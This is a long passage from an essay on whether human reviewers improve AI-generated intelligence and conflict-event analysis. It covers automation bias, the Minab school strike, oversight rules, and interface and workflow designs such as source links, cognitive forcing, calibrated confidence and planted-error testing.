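4. The reviewer has the authority to overrule the system.
5. The reviewer's decisions make the result better than the system's output alone.

No reviewer catches everything, so "safe" can only mean safer here. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine doesn't reduce the risks by itself. The premises about the reviewer's evidence, time, knowledge and authority are reasons to expect an improvement, but a reviewer who has all four can still make the results worse.

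### What the reviewer sees

Software has usually chosen the evidence before a person reviews it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls an extreme case the triage trap. The system filters out competing hypotheses and shows a commander one "best" target, so the commander only approves that target instead of choosing between options. Training people to be more sceptical does little about this, because they have nothing to compare the target with. An analyst who sees only the defence ministry's account of the Dareva explosion also has nothing to compare it with.

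Supporters of review can reply that nobody sees everything, and that an agency can have someone read a random sample of what the system discarded. Sampling detects common mistakes well but often misses rare ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, the program left 9,410 unflagged. If an analyst reads 300 of these at random and finds no attack, attacks are unlikely to make up more than about 1% of the unflagged reports. But 1% would be 94 attacks, nearly as many as the 100 in the entire stream. The essay in War on the Rocks instead proposes that military doctrine specify where a system must show competing hypotheses, even if that takes longer.

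### Twenty-four seconds per item

An analyst who has to clear 1,200 flagged items in an eight-hour shift has 24 seconds for each, even without a break. At 240 words a minute, that is enough to read about 96 words, with no time left to think about them. If comparing a record with the original report takes three minutes, one analyst can check 160 items in a shift, and the ministry would need eight analysts to check all 1,200.

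Experienced people get through a large pile by clearing most items quickly and saving their time for the rest. An analyst who clears 1,100 items in ten seconds each has almost three minutes left for each of the other 100. This depends on recognising in ten seconds which 100 need attention, and a record that blames the wrong side for an attack looks like any other record. The analyst will probably use the system's own confidence scores to choose, and then the review covers only errors in records that the system scored low.

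The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the opposite complaint, that as long as a person decides, the process runs at human speed, however fast the software is. But the article limits this argument to a specific class of decisions, and counts intelligence analysis among the work where people add real value. Unlike a crew facing an incoming missile, a ministry that wants its conflict summary by nine o'clock instead of eleven has usually set that deadline itself and could extend it.

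More time may not be enough if the workplace still rewards those who finish early. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms change how analysts form judgements. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, he writes that these platforms have made it much faster to combine, summarise and present intelligence, but that they reward work that is quick to produce and easy to take in. It gradually becomes harder for analysts to sustain deeper understanding and to withhold judgements that the evidence doesn't support. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error, so an agency may not notice until failures appear on a large scale.

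Suppose two analysts receive the five reports about the Dareva grain store. One publishes within ten minutes that the Northern Front attacked it, while the other reports that evening that nobody has established who fired. If the platform displays how quickly each analyst publishes and how many people read the result, the faster analyst will look better nearly every week, and new staff will learn from that example even if no manager asks them to be careless.

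There is also a good case for speed and legibility. According to a separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, considered analysis useless if it arrived too late. Analysts worked to tight deadlines long before they had dashboards, so some of the pressure Edmondson describes is probably not new. His argument is plausible but difficult to test, because damage that rarely produces an immediate error won't appear in an agency's error statistics. An agency could have specialists grade old assessments without knowing their dates, and see whether analysts considered fewer alternatives after a new platform arrived. Edmondson proposes making the analyst's choice of posture explicit, which would presumably include saying when a quick answer has taken priority over a fuller one.

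### Knowledge from outside the system

An analyst who knows a district only from the system's map can't use that knowledge to check the map. This problem can grow with use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a machine's recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Debora Pfaff's article on models as co-authors, adds that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass an illusion of understanding on to colleagues. If one analyst repeats a model's account in a paper, a colleague who reads both may think two independent sources agree.

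A reviewer can be useful by making different mistakes from the system, even without knowing more than it does. Someone who speaks the local language and can telephone the hospital in Dareva may correct the death toll without understanding anything about language models. This is the best argument for human review, but it is weakest for neglected regions. Supporters of automation expect it to help most with countries that no analyst covers full-time, but nobody on the staff knows enough about those countries to contradict the system.

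### Authority to overrule

Formal authority to overrule the system may have little effect if using it is difficult or risky. Rejecting an alert might require a written explanation and a call to the supplier, while accepting it takes a click. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring people to type in a correction made them more willing to accept a wrong value. Rejecting an alert also puts the analyst's reputation at risk, because analysts are blamed personally for rejecting a true warning but can blame the system if they pass on a false one. Although an analyst can delete a false record, somebody else usually controls the rule that produced it, so the same mistake may recur.

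Managers can remove much of this burden by making it as easy to reject as to approve. It is harder to decide whether reviewers should have the authority to reject at all. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible, but the Navy's flight manual advises pilots to stay out of the loop.

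The example is good evidence that human control does not always add safety. It applies less well to event analysis, because engineers can define a successful launch and test the computer on very large numbers of launches, which nobody can do for coups. A ministry could still reasonably apply the lesson to narrow fields such as dates or coordinates, if tests showed that staff edits introduced more errors than they removed.

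### Whether the person improves the answer

Suppose an analyst and a system both answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a report describes an attack on civilians. The analyst is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

chance of disagreement = (80% × 10%) + (20% × 90%) = 8% + 18% = 26%

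Review can change the result only when the analyst and the system disagree. They are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they disagree in the remaining 26%. The system is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements (about 69%) and the analyst in the other 8. The analyst's review therefore improves on the system only if the analyst chooses correctly in more than 69% of disagreements.

| How the analyst settles disagreements | Correct choices in disagreements | Overall accuracy |
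|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 31% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 85% |
| Always follows the system | 69% | 90% |
| Looks again and usually chooses well | 80% | 93% |
| Always chooses correctly | 100% | 98% |

An analyst who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results, but only by knowing when to defer to it. When the two disagree, one way to decide is to check the original report, which gives the analyst new evidence.

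The calculation depends heavily on the analyst and the system making independent errors. If they rely on the same sources, they might both be wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%, even though each is as accurate as before. They would then disagree in only 14% of cases, and the system would be right in 12 of those 14. The analyst would have to choose correctly in more than 86% of disagreements to improve on the system alone, and even perfect choices would raise accuracy only to 92%.

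Older experiments suggest that people often fail to meet this requirement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, as one would expect if people struggle to tell when to defer. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so they are now mainly a historical record.

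Results with language models are more mixed. In the study by Nitzl and colleagues, soldiers with a search tool scored well above those without one, but the experiment didn't test the tool alone, so it can't show whether soldiers using the tool did better than the tool would have by itself.

A trial from October 2026 raises doubts about whether reviewers keep an independent view. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, for a realistic statistical analysis. They were evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, as Turner explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). They faced choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and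 didn't tell the participants.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the random draws were even, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The rate would be 86% if the agent determined about 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently.

Both options were defensible, so 86% isn't an error rate, and following the agent may have been a sensible way to save effort. But event analysts make similar choices, such as whether to compare provinces by total attacks or by attacks per resident, and those choices can change which province looks worst. Turner also reports that about half of the surveyed analysts later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's. An agency therefore can't find out whether its reviewers exercise independent judgement just by asking them.

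### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is a difficult case for the argument, because people had information that could have prevented it. Iranian authorities say more than 175 children and teachers were killed (Reuters, carried by Al-Monitor, 2026). A preliminary American inquiry found that the US military had fired the missile because of a targeting error (Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026).

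The outdated data is also well documented. According to The New York Times (2026), the school was fenced off from the neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that watchtowers had gone and that the site had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to the headquarters running the war. That account comes from people briefed on the preliminary findings, and in March investigators didn't fully understand how the old data had got through.

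Officials and journalists disagree about the part AI played. In March, officials doubted that new technology was the cause, but Torpey reports that by September some were blaming overreliance on it. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also doubted that technology was the cause. Semafor points out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site already on file. The Arms Control Association calls AI's role unclear, but its account of the preliminary assessment says that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

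Later reports give more detail about the human failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those claims come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

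A published investigation could settle much of this. According to a letter on Senator Gallego's website, investigators had reportedly submitted their findings in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Associated Press (2026) noted the same month that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame. President Trump had earlier said he thought Iran was responsible, a claim that Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* describes as made without evidence. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections.

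If the reporting is right, several of the premises failed whether or not software put the school on the list. A reviewer who saw only the label "military" didn't see the relevant evidence. The analyst's note contained the kind of independent knowledge that review needs, but it didn't reach the people approving the strike. Those who warned about old intelligence evidently couldn't get anyone to act on their warnings. Adding another person to approve the same outdated record would probably have changed nothing, because that person would have repeated the database's error.

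A short check against an outside source might well have identified the school. It had a website, and Semafor notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Lawfare argues that the problem is the Defense Department's flawed process for selecting targets, not whether that process included AI. That seems right as a judgement about responsibility, but software can contribute to an error without choosing the target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a faster process leaves less time to check each one unless the number of reviewers grows with it. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether a person had verified the school as a target, but no public account states whether anyone did or how long any check took.

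### Analysis as delegation

The analyst can also be seen as someone who delegates work to a model, rather than as a reviewer standing between a machine and a decision. *AI and Expertise*, another essay published by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, defines intelligence as delegation. William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, points out that policymakers can't attend another government's private meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate the work of gathering and interpreting information. On this view, an analyst who gives part of that work to a model is passing on a task that policymakers had already delegated, and the question is how to manage that well.

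The idea exposes a weakness in the five premises. A minister who relies on human analysts usually hasn't seen the evidence, has perhaps ten minutes, and may know nothing about Dareva from any other source. By the premises' standard, the minister's approval of an intelligence paper is close to nominal. Governments accept this because they can choose analysts for a task, check their record, question them, and hold someone responsible for the result. An agency could treat a model similarly and give it a task, such as sorting reports, only where tests show that it does the task reliably.

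Delegating work to software differs from delegating it to staff. Copies of one model may all misread a report in the same way, so a minister can't rely on them for a second opinion as they could on two analysts who trained in different places. An analyst who gets something badly wrong may lose a promotion, and so has a reason to be careful, but the agency can't discipline a model in that way. A person has to remain responsible for choosing the model and for how it is used. If that person can't judge the model's work, the agency has handed over control of the work as well as the work itself.

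How far analysts can delegate also depends on the task. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that when a system describes current conditions, users can base their trust on factors such as the origin and quality of its data and its past performance in different settings. These factors help least with plans, predictions and judgements of an enemy's intentions, because nobody can know in advance whether such outputs are true. A failed plan may still have been the best one available. For event monitoring, this suggests delegating the coding of records fairly freely, subject to testing, while keeping much closer human control over statements about why the army moved. Martin's view is more realistic than the five premises for most routine work, but the reviewer's evidence, time and knowledge still matter a great deal for judgements about intentions, which nobody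 can score with confidence afterwards.

### What official rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the main American standard for intelligence analysis, regulates the quality of the product. It sets nine standards, including describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from judgement and considering alternatives. The faulty summary of the Dareva explosion would fail all four of these. None of the nine requires a person to review a machine's draft or specifies how long a review should take. A machine-written report could therefore meet all nine without human review, and an analyst's signature does not guarantee that a report meets them.

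The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards date from a time of long written reports and need updating for AI. It recommends that analysts record the data and prompts they used and why they chose a particular model. It also warns that high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and says dashboards should include the same statements of uncertainty as text. According to the article, a newer directive on AI covers some of this, but agencies still have to integrate the directive with their rules on data and analysis.

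The Pentagon's principal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it doesn't cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems, name one accountable person for each attack that involves them, and require operators to review every machine-generated target carefully at each stage. Event-monitoring software is even further removed from weapons, so the directive as written doesn't protect its users either.

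A framework issued by the Biden administration in October 2024 barred US agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later adopted similar labelling. President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025, so the framework is better evidence of what officials considered necessary in 2024 than of what binds agencies now.

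Britain has relied on directives and guidance instead of a general AI law. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires teams to assign responsibility for AI systems and manage their risks. The government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Departments must decide which stages those are, so one that automates coding and has a person sign the final report could reasonably believe it complies.

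The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed text on human oversight. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match the premises about knowledge and authority quite closely, though the Act sets no minimum time for a review. Most of them were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

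The delay makes little difference to conflict monitoring. The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A diplomatic service's conflict map might not fall under that exclusion, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include monitoring wars and protests abroad, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply.

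## Design choices that keep the judgement with the analyst

Rules on human oversight mostly leave agencies to decide what an analyst sees and in what order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, examines over-reliance at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Telling users to be careful does not change the design or the organisation. Changes to the screen or the workflow can do more, but each addresses a particular failure and has drawbacks.

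### Source links and explanations

Linking each statement to its source helps an analyst catch claims that no report contains. Clicking on a death toll should open the original report at the sentence that gives it, because an analyst in a hurry won't search ten pages to confirm one number.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of source links on 308 American adults. Participants saw a fictional chatbot's answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then gave their own. The researchers varied whether the chatbot was right and whether it gave an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the share of participants who submitted the chatbot's answer as their own.

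| What came with the answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Source links alone led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas explanations alone led them to accept more of both. The benefit of links was modest, as participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers and clicked on a source only about 28% of the time. But the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so analysts working in their own field would probably accept fewer wrong answers even without links.

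Links made participants spend longer on the chatbot's answers, especially the wrong ones, where the extra time was useful. The average rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes for wrong answers, but only from 1.05 to 1.24 for right ones. Links also made participants more confident, even when the chatbot was wrong, so an analyst may feel reassured by links without opening them.

A link should lead to the earliest available source of a claim. In the faulty summary of the Dareva explosion, the accusation against the rebels should link to the news agency's text, and the software could list the newspaper's and foreign broadcaster's reports underneath as copies. Even good links can't show an analyst what the summary left out.

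Explanations have been studied for longer, with more disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes people as weighing effort against benefit, and checking advice when that is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

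A useful explanation of an event record might highlight the words "fired on people queuing for bread" in the radio report. An analyst can check the label "attack on civilians" against those words in seconds. A paragraph about why the incident fits the pattern of one-sided violence would take longer to read and give the analyst no wording from the report to compare with the label.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes a plausible explanation, which makes sense to the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence. The small models in Muki and Owolabi's test had this problem, because their explanations seldom mentioned the wording that had changed their labels. Analysts should therefore use an explanation to find the evidence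 rather than rely on it as an account of the model's reasons.

A system that turns an analyst's question into a database search can make its answer easier to check by showing the search. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when it was split into steps and assumptions they could edit. In such a system, an analyst who asks about attacks near Dareva could see and correct the dates, event types and distance used in the search.

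### Gaps and conflicts between sources

The screen could list the three death tolls reported for the Dareva explosion side by side, with the source of each, instead of merging the conflicting reports.

Kim and colleagues found some support for leaving contradictions visible. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. They also warn that readers may miss a contradiction in a long or technical text, which is a good reason for software to show the conflicting figures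 together.

Gaps are harder to show because there is no text to highlight. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend telling users what a system can find and what it will probably miss. For example, a line beneath the map could show how many local sources published anything from each district that week.

Too many warnings would make all of them easy to ignore. As with uncertainty on maps, designers should prioritise warnings that could change a decision, such as when sources dispute who fired or when one source reports three times as many deaths as another. A disagreement over whether a clash began at six or seven o'clock can stay in the record's details.

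### Recording a view before seeing the system's

An analyst who reads an AI summary before forming a view may adopt its framing without noticing. One remedy is to make the analyst record a view before the system's answer appears. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a possible interface in which the AI panel stays hidden until the user has entered an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%.

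An event analyst could read the main reports on the Dareva explosion, enter an estimate such as "attacker unknown, at least nine dead, 70% confident", and then open the summary. If the summary names the rebels as the attackers, the analyst has a reason to ask what evidence supports that. The paper on accounting doesn't test its design on users, and it acknowledges that an early estimate might reinforce a mistaken first view.

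Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to *AI Watchdog*, withholding advice or asking people to commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people relied on AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed a hypothesis before seeing its advice.

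But the method doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. In that study, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. An agency should therefore test the method on its own staff.

A lighter version is to ask the analyst a question after they have seen the system's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), some users had to respond to a prompt about assumptions or a "what if" prompt before submitting their evaluation of an AI's plan and draft. An event analyst might have to answer "What would the reports look like if the army had fired the shells?" This takes less time than forming a separate view, but the analyst has already seen the system's framing.

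Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may protect them from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time.

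Berger and colleagues propose a different workflow. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. Take the earlier example of an analyst who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the second analyst is also right 80% of the time:

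accuracy = 72% both right + (8% × 80%) + (18% × 80%) = 92.8%

Only the first analyst is right in 8% of cases, and only the system is right in 18%. The method beats the system alone by almost three points and needs the second analyst in 26% of cases.

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who were given the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers combined decisions that people had already made separately, so they haven't shown how working teams would use the method.

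But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead a system often mislead people too. The method therefore suits routine labels, where average accuracy matters most. When the agency relies on people to catch a rare mistake, as with an accusation of a massacre, both analysts should also go back to the original reports and discuss why they disagree.

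### Confidence figures that match measured accuracy

A confidence figure of 90% is useful if about 90 of every 100 records with that figure are right. Otherwise it can mislead the people who take it into account, as the "well-tested" label did in the West Point experiment.

Muki and Owolabi used the Brier score to check the confidence scores of the four general models in their test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A record with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The models were generally overconfident, and the same stated confidence corresponded to different levels of accuracy across models and countries.

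They then corrected the figures using isotonic regression, which replaces each of the model's scores with its measured accuracy at that level, without reversing the order of any two scores. This reduced the Brier score by an average of 28% in Cameroon and 17% in Nigeria. Rescaling all of a model's scores by one constant barely helped.

The correction needs a set of human-checked records for each model, and preferably for each country. It may stop working when the supplier updates the model or a war changes how journalists write. A neglected country may have too few checked records for a reliable correction, and showing "not enough data" is then more honest than showing a percentage.

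### A review queue with invented numbers

Well-calibrated confidence figures can help people decide which records to check. In an invented example, a system produces 2,000 records a day and 6% of them, or 120, are wrong. Reviewers check the 300 records with the lowest confidence figures, which contain 60% of the errors, or 72. They catch 80% of those, or about 58.

| | Records | Errors before review | Errors after review |
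|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 300 | 72 | 14 |
| Accepted automatically | 1,700 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 62 |

The error rate falls from 6% to about 3.1%. In general:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors in the queue × share caught)

In this example, the final error rate is 6% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 3.12%. Perfect reviewers would lower it only to 2.4%, because they would not see the 48 errors among the accepted records. If the system picked the 300 records at random, they would contain 15% of the errors, and the final rate would be about 5.3%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from sending reviewers the records most likely to contain errors.

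The assumption that 15% of the records contain 60% of the errors may be too optimistic. The equivalent shares for the small models Muki and Owolabi tested can be calculated from their accuracy figures. In Nigeria, the 16% of events about which Llama was least confident contained roughly 30% of its errors. With that share, the error rate in the example would fall only to about 4.6%. In Cameroon, Llama's least certain 36% of events contained about 41% of its errors, hardly better than choosing at random. Mistral did better in Nigeria, where its least certain 44% contained about 85% of its errors, but few agencies could review so many records.

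An agency can estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample of the accepted records. Suppose it checks 85 of the 1,700 each day. In truth, 48 of the 1,700 (2.8%) are wrong, so it will find an average of 2.4 errors a day. But on about one day in 11 it will find none, and about as often it will find five or more, which would suggest an error rate of at least 5.9%. Combining the results from several days gives a steadier estimate.

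| Days of checking | Records checked | Errors found, about 19 times in 20 | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5.9% |
| 5 | 425 | 6 to 19 | 1.4 to 4.5% |
| 20 | 1,700 | 35 to 61 | 2.1 to 3.6% |

A manager who retrains the model after one bad day may be reacting to chance, and one good day doesn't prove the system is safe. Even 20 days can't give a reliable error rate for a small province that contributes only ten records to the sample.

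The table assumes that the checkers find every error. If they see the system's answer and miss a fifth of the errors, they will estimate a rate of about 2.3% instead of 2.8%. It is better for them to code the original report themselves and then compare their record with the system's. The agency also needs to sample the reports the system discarded.

### Where to concentrate review

A review queue sorted only by uncertainty puts the system's confident mistakes last, and these may include the most serious ones. An agency can instead rank records by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a date has a 20% chance of being wrong and a harm rating of 1, while a record blaming an army for a massacre has a 4% chance of being wrong and a harm rating of 20. The date scores 0.2 and the accusation 0.8, so a reviewer should check the accusation first. The people responsible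 for the consequences, not the software supplier, should set the harm ratings.

The agency could also reserve places in the queue for certain records, however confident the system is. Records that might trigger an evacuation, sanctions or a public accusation belong there because the stakes are high. Records from thinly covered regions deserve extra attention because there may never be a second report to contradict a mistake. Disputed claims about who carried out an attack also need human review, because some models are sensitive to wording and to the type of attacker.

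Models make more errors in some countries than in others, so a single worldwide confidence threshold would allocate reviewers' time poorly. The agency should set thresholds by region and adjust them using the results of the random checks.

Reserving a third of the 300 places for serious, thinly covered or disputed cases would probably leave the overall error rate somewhat above 3.1%, because those records would displace others that are more likely to be wrong. The higher rate is worth accepting if the agency finds more of the errors that could start a diplomatic crisis, even if it finds fewer wrong dates.

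### Machine-generated labels

A "machine-generated" label stops readers from assuming that a person has checked the text, but it can also make them reject good information. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The researchers varied whether the recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI, and participants tended to disagree with it when it appeared to come from an AI.

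Specific labels should help more than general ones, because they show readers which step to question. "Machine-translated from a radio report; location not checked" points to possible mistakes in the translation and the location, while "made with AI" could apply to nearly every product. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's matrix of automated steps follows the same principle.

Labels are easy to add, but keeping them accurate takes discipline. The most dangerous label may be "human-reviewed" on a batch that somebody approved with one click. A label should state what the reviewer did, such as "compared with the original report". The software should allow that wording only if the reviewer opened the report, though opening it doesn't prove that they read it.

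### A second model as checker

A second model can compare every sentence of a summary with the original reports much faster than a person can, but it may accept the first model's conclusions instead of checking them.

*Trusting the Tool* measured this risk using computer code instead of news. Eleven model configurations looked for security flaws using notes that appeared to come from another program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False reassurance, such as a claim that a missing safety check was present, lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and in two configurations they raised it, apparently because the alarm led the model to examine the right line, where it found the safety check.

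For event monitoring, this suggests that telling a checker "no other incidents reported" or "all sources agree" is more dangerous than telling them "this death toll may be wrong", because a warning prompts them to search and reassurance can lead them to stop.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably solve the problem. Presenting the reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the improvement didn't hold up on new code. The researchers then had the model check each note in a separate request, then showed it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

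A checker should receive one statement from an event summary and the original reports, without the summarising model's confidence score or reasoning. To look for omissions, it should list the events in the reports before it sees the summary, so that software can compare that list with the events in the summary. An analyst would then look only at the differences.

Checking one model's output with a second takes little computing, but both models may make the same mistakes. A green tick marked "verified by a second AI" could also make the analyst less careful, so it is safer to show where the models disagree and leave out the tick.

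### Planted errors and records of overrides

An agency can test how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue. Counting the errors they report isn't enough, because that count leaves out the ones they miss. A supervisor might change an actor, move a clash to the wrong town or record the anniversary of an attack as a new attack, then see whether the reviewer notices. The reviewer gets feedback straight away, and the software removes the planted record before anyone publishes it.

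If one reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94%. If ten reviewers together catch 160 of 200, the range for the team narrows to about 74 to 85%. Over 20 working days the queue would contain 6,000 records, so 200 planted ones would make up about 3% of it. Managers should use individual results for training rather than discipline, because staff who fear punishment may reject correct records to be safe.

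The trainer deliberately removes an event from a summary, gives the analyst the full set of reports, and counts how often the final brief leaves the event out. This exercise needs a separate practice feed, because deleting a real attack from the live map could mislead someone.

There is little evidence that this kind of training works. Khan, Prithula and Kumar (2025), in *The VECTOR7.COMPETE*, propose laboratory exercises in which cyber analysts learn to detect unreliable AI guidance and earn a credential for it. *Embracing Emerging Tech To Educate Tomorrow's Officers* proposes military exercises with manipulated information, followed by a discussion of how the officers reached their conclusions. Neither proposal shows that trained people later catch more errors.

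Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is a stronger claim than the West Point comparison supports. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet only that training "could be effective".

Real corrections provide further evidence if the software records them properly. For each override, the log should contain the original and corrected values, the passage that supports the correction, a short reason such as "wrong date" or "breaks the codebook rule", and the model and codebook versions. If analysts override the label "attack on civilians" on 40 arrests in a month, someone should rewrite the label's definition and test the new version on old records before using it.

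Reviewers should be able to reject a record with one click and fill in the details later, so that rejecting a record is as easy as accepting it. When the agency retrains the model, it shouldn't treat every accepted record as correct, because reviewers will have missed some errors. The blind random checks provide better training examples because they cover all kinds of accepted records and the checker doesn't see the system's answer first.

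Somebody has to be responsible for reading the log and making changes. Otherwise, analysts will correct the same mistake every week and eventually stop reporting it.

### Keeping analysts able to work without the system

Analysts who always start from a machine's draft get less practice reading raw reports, and later have less knowledge to check the draft against. In her CIA journal article, Debora Pfaff is particularly concerned about junior staff, who learn to think analytically through repeated discussions with mentors. A model that supplies the first draft may replace some of those discussions. Berger and colleagues also mention loss of skill as a risk of AI advice but don't measure it.

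Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts used.
2. Require methods that keep human thinking at the centre, such as dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all arrive at the same answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise AI's limitations, including invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
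5. Keep audit logs, validate output, and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

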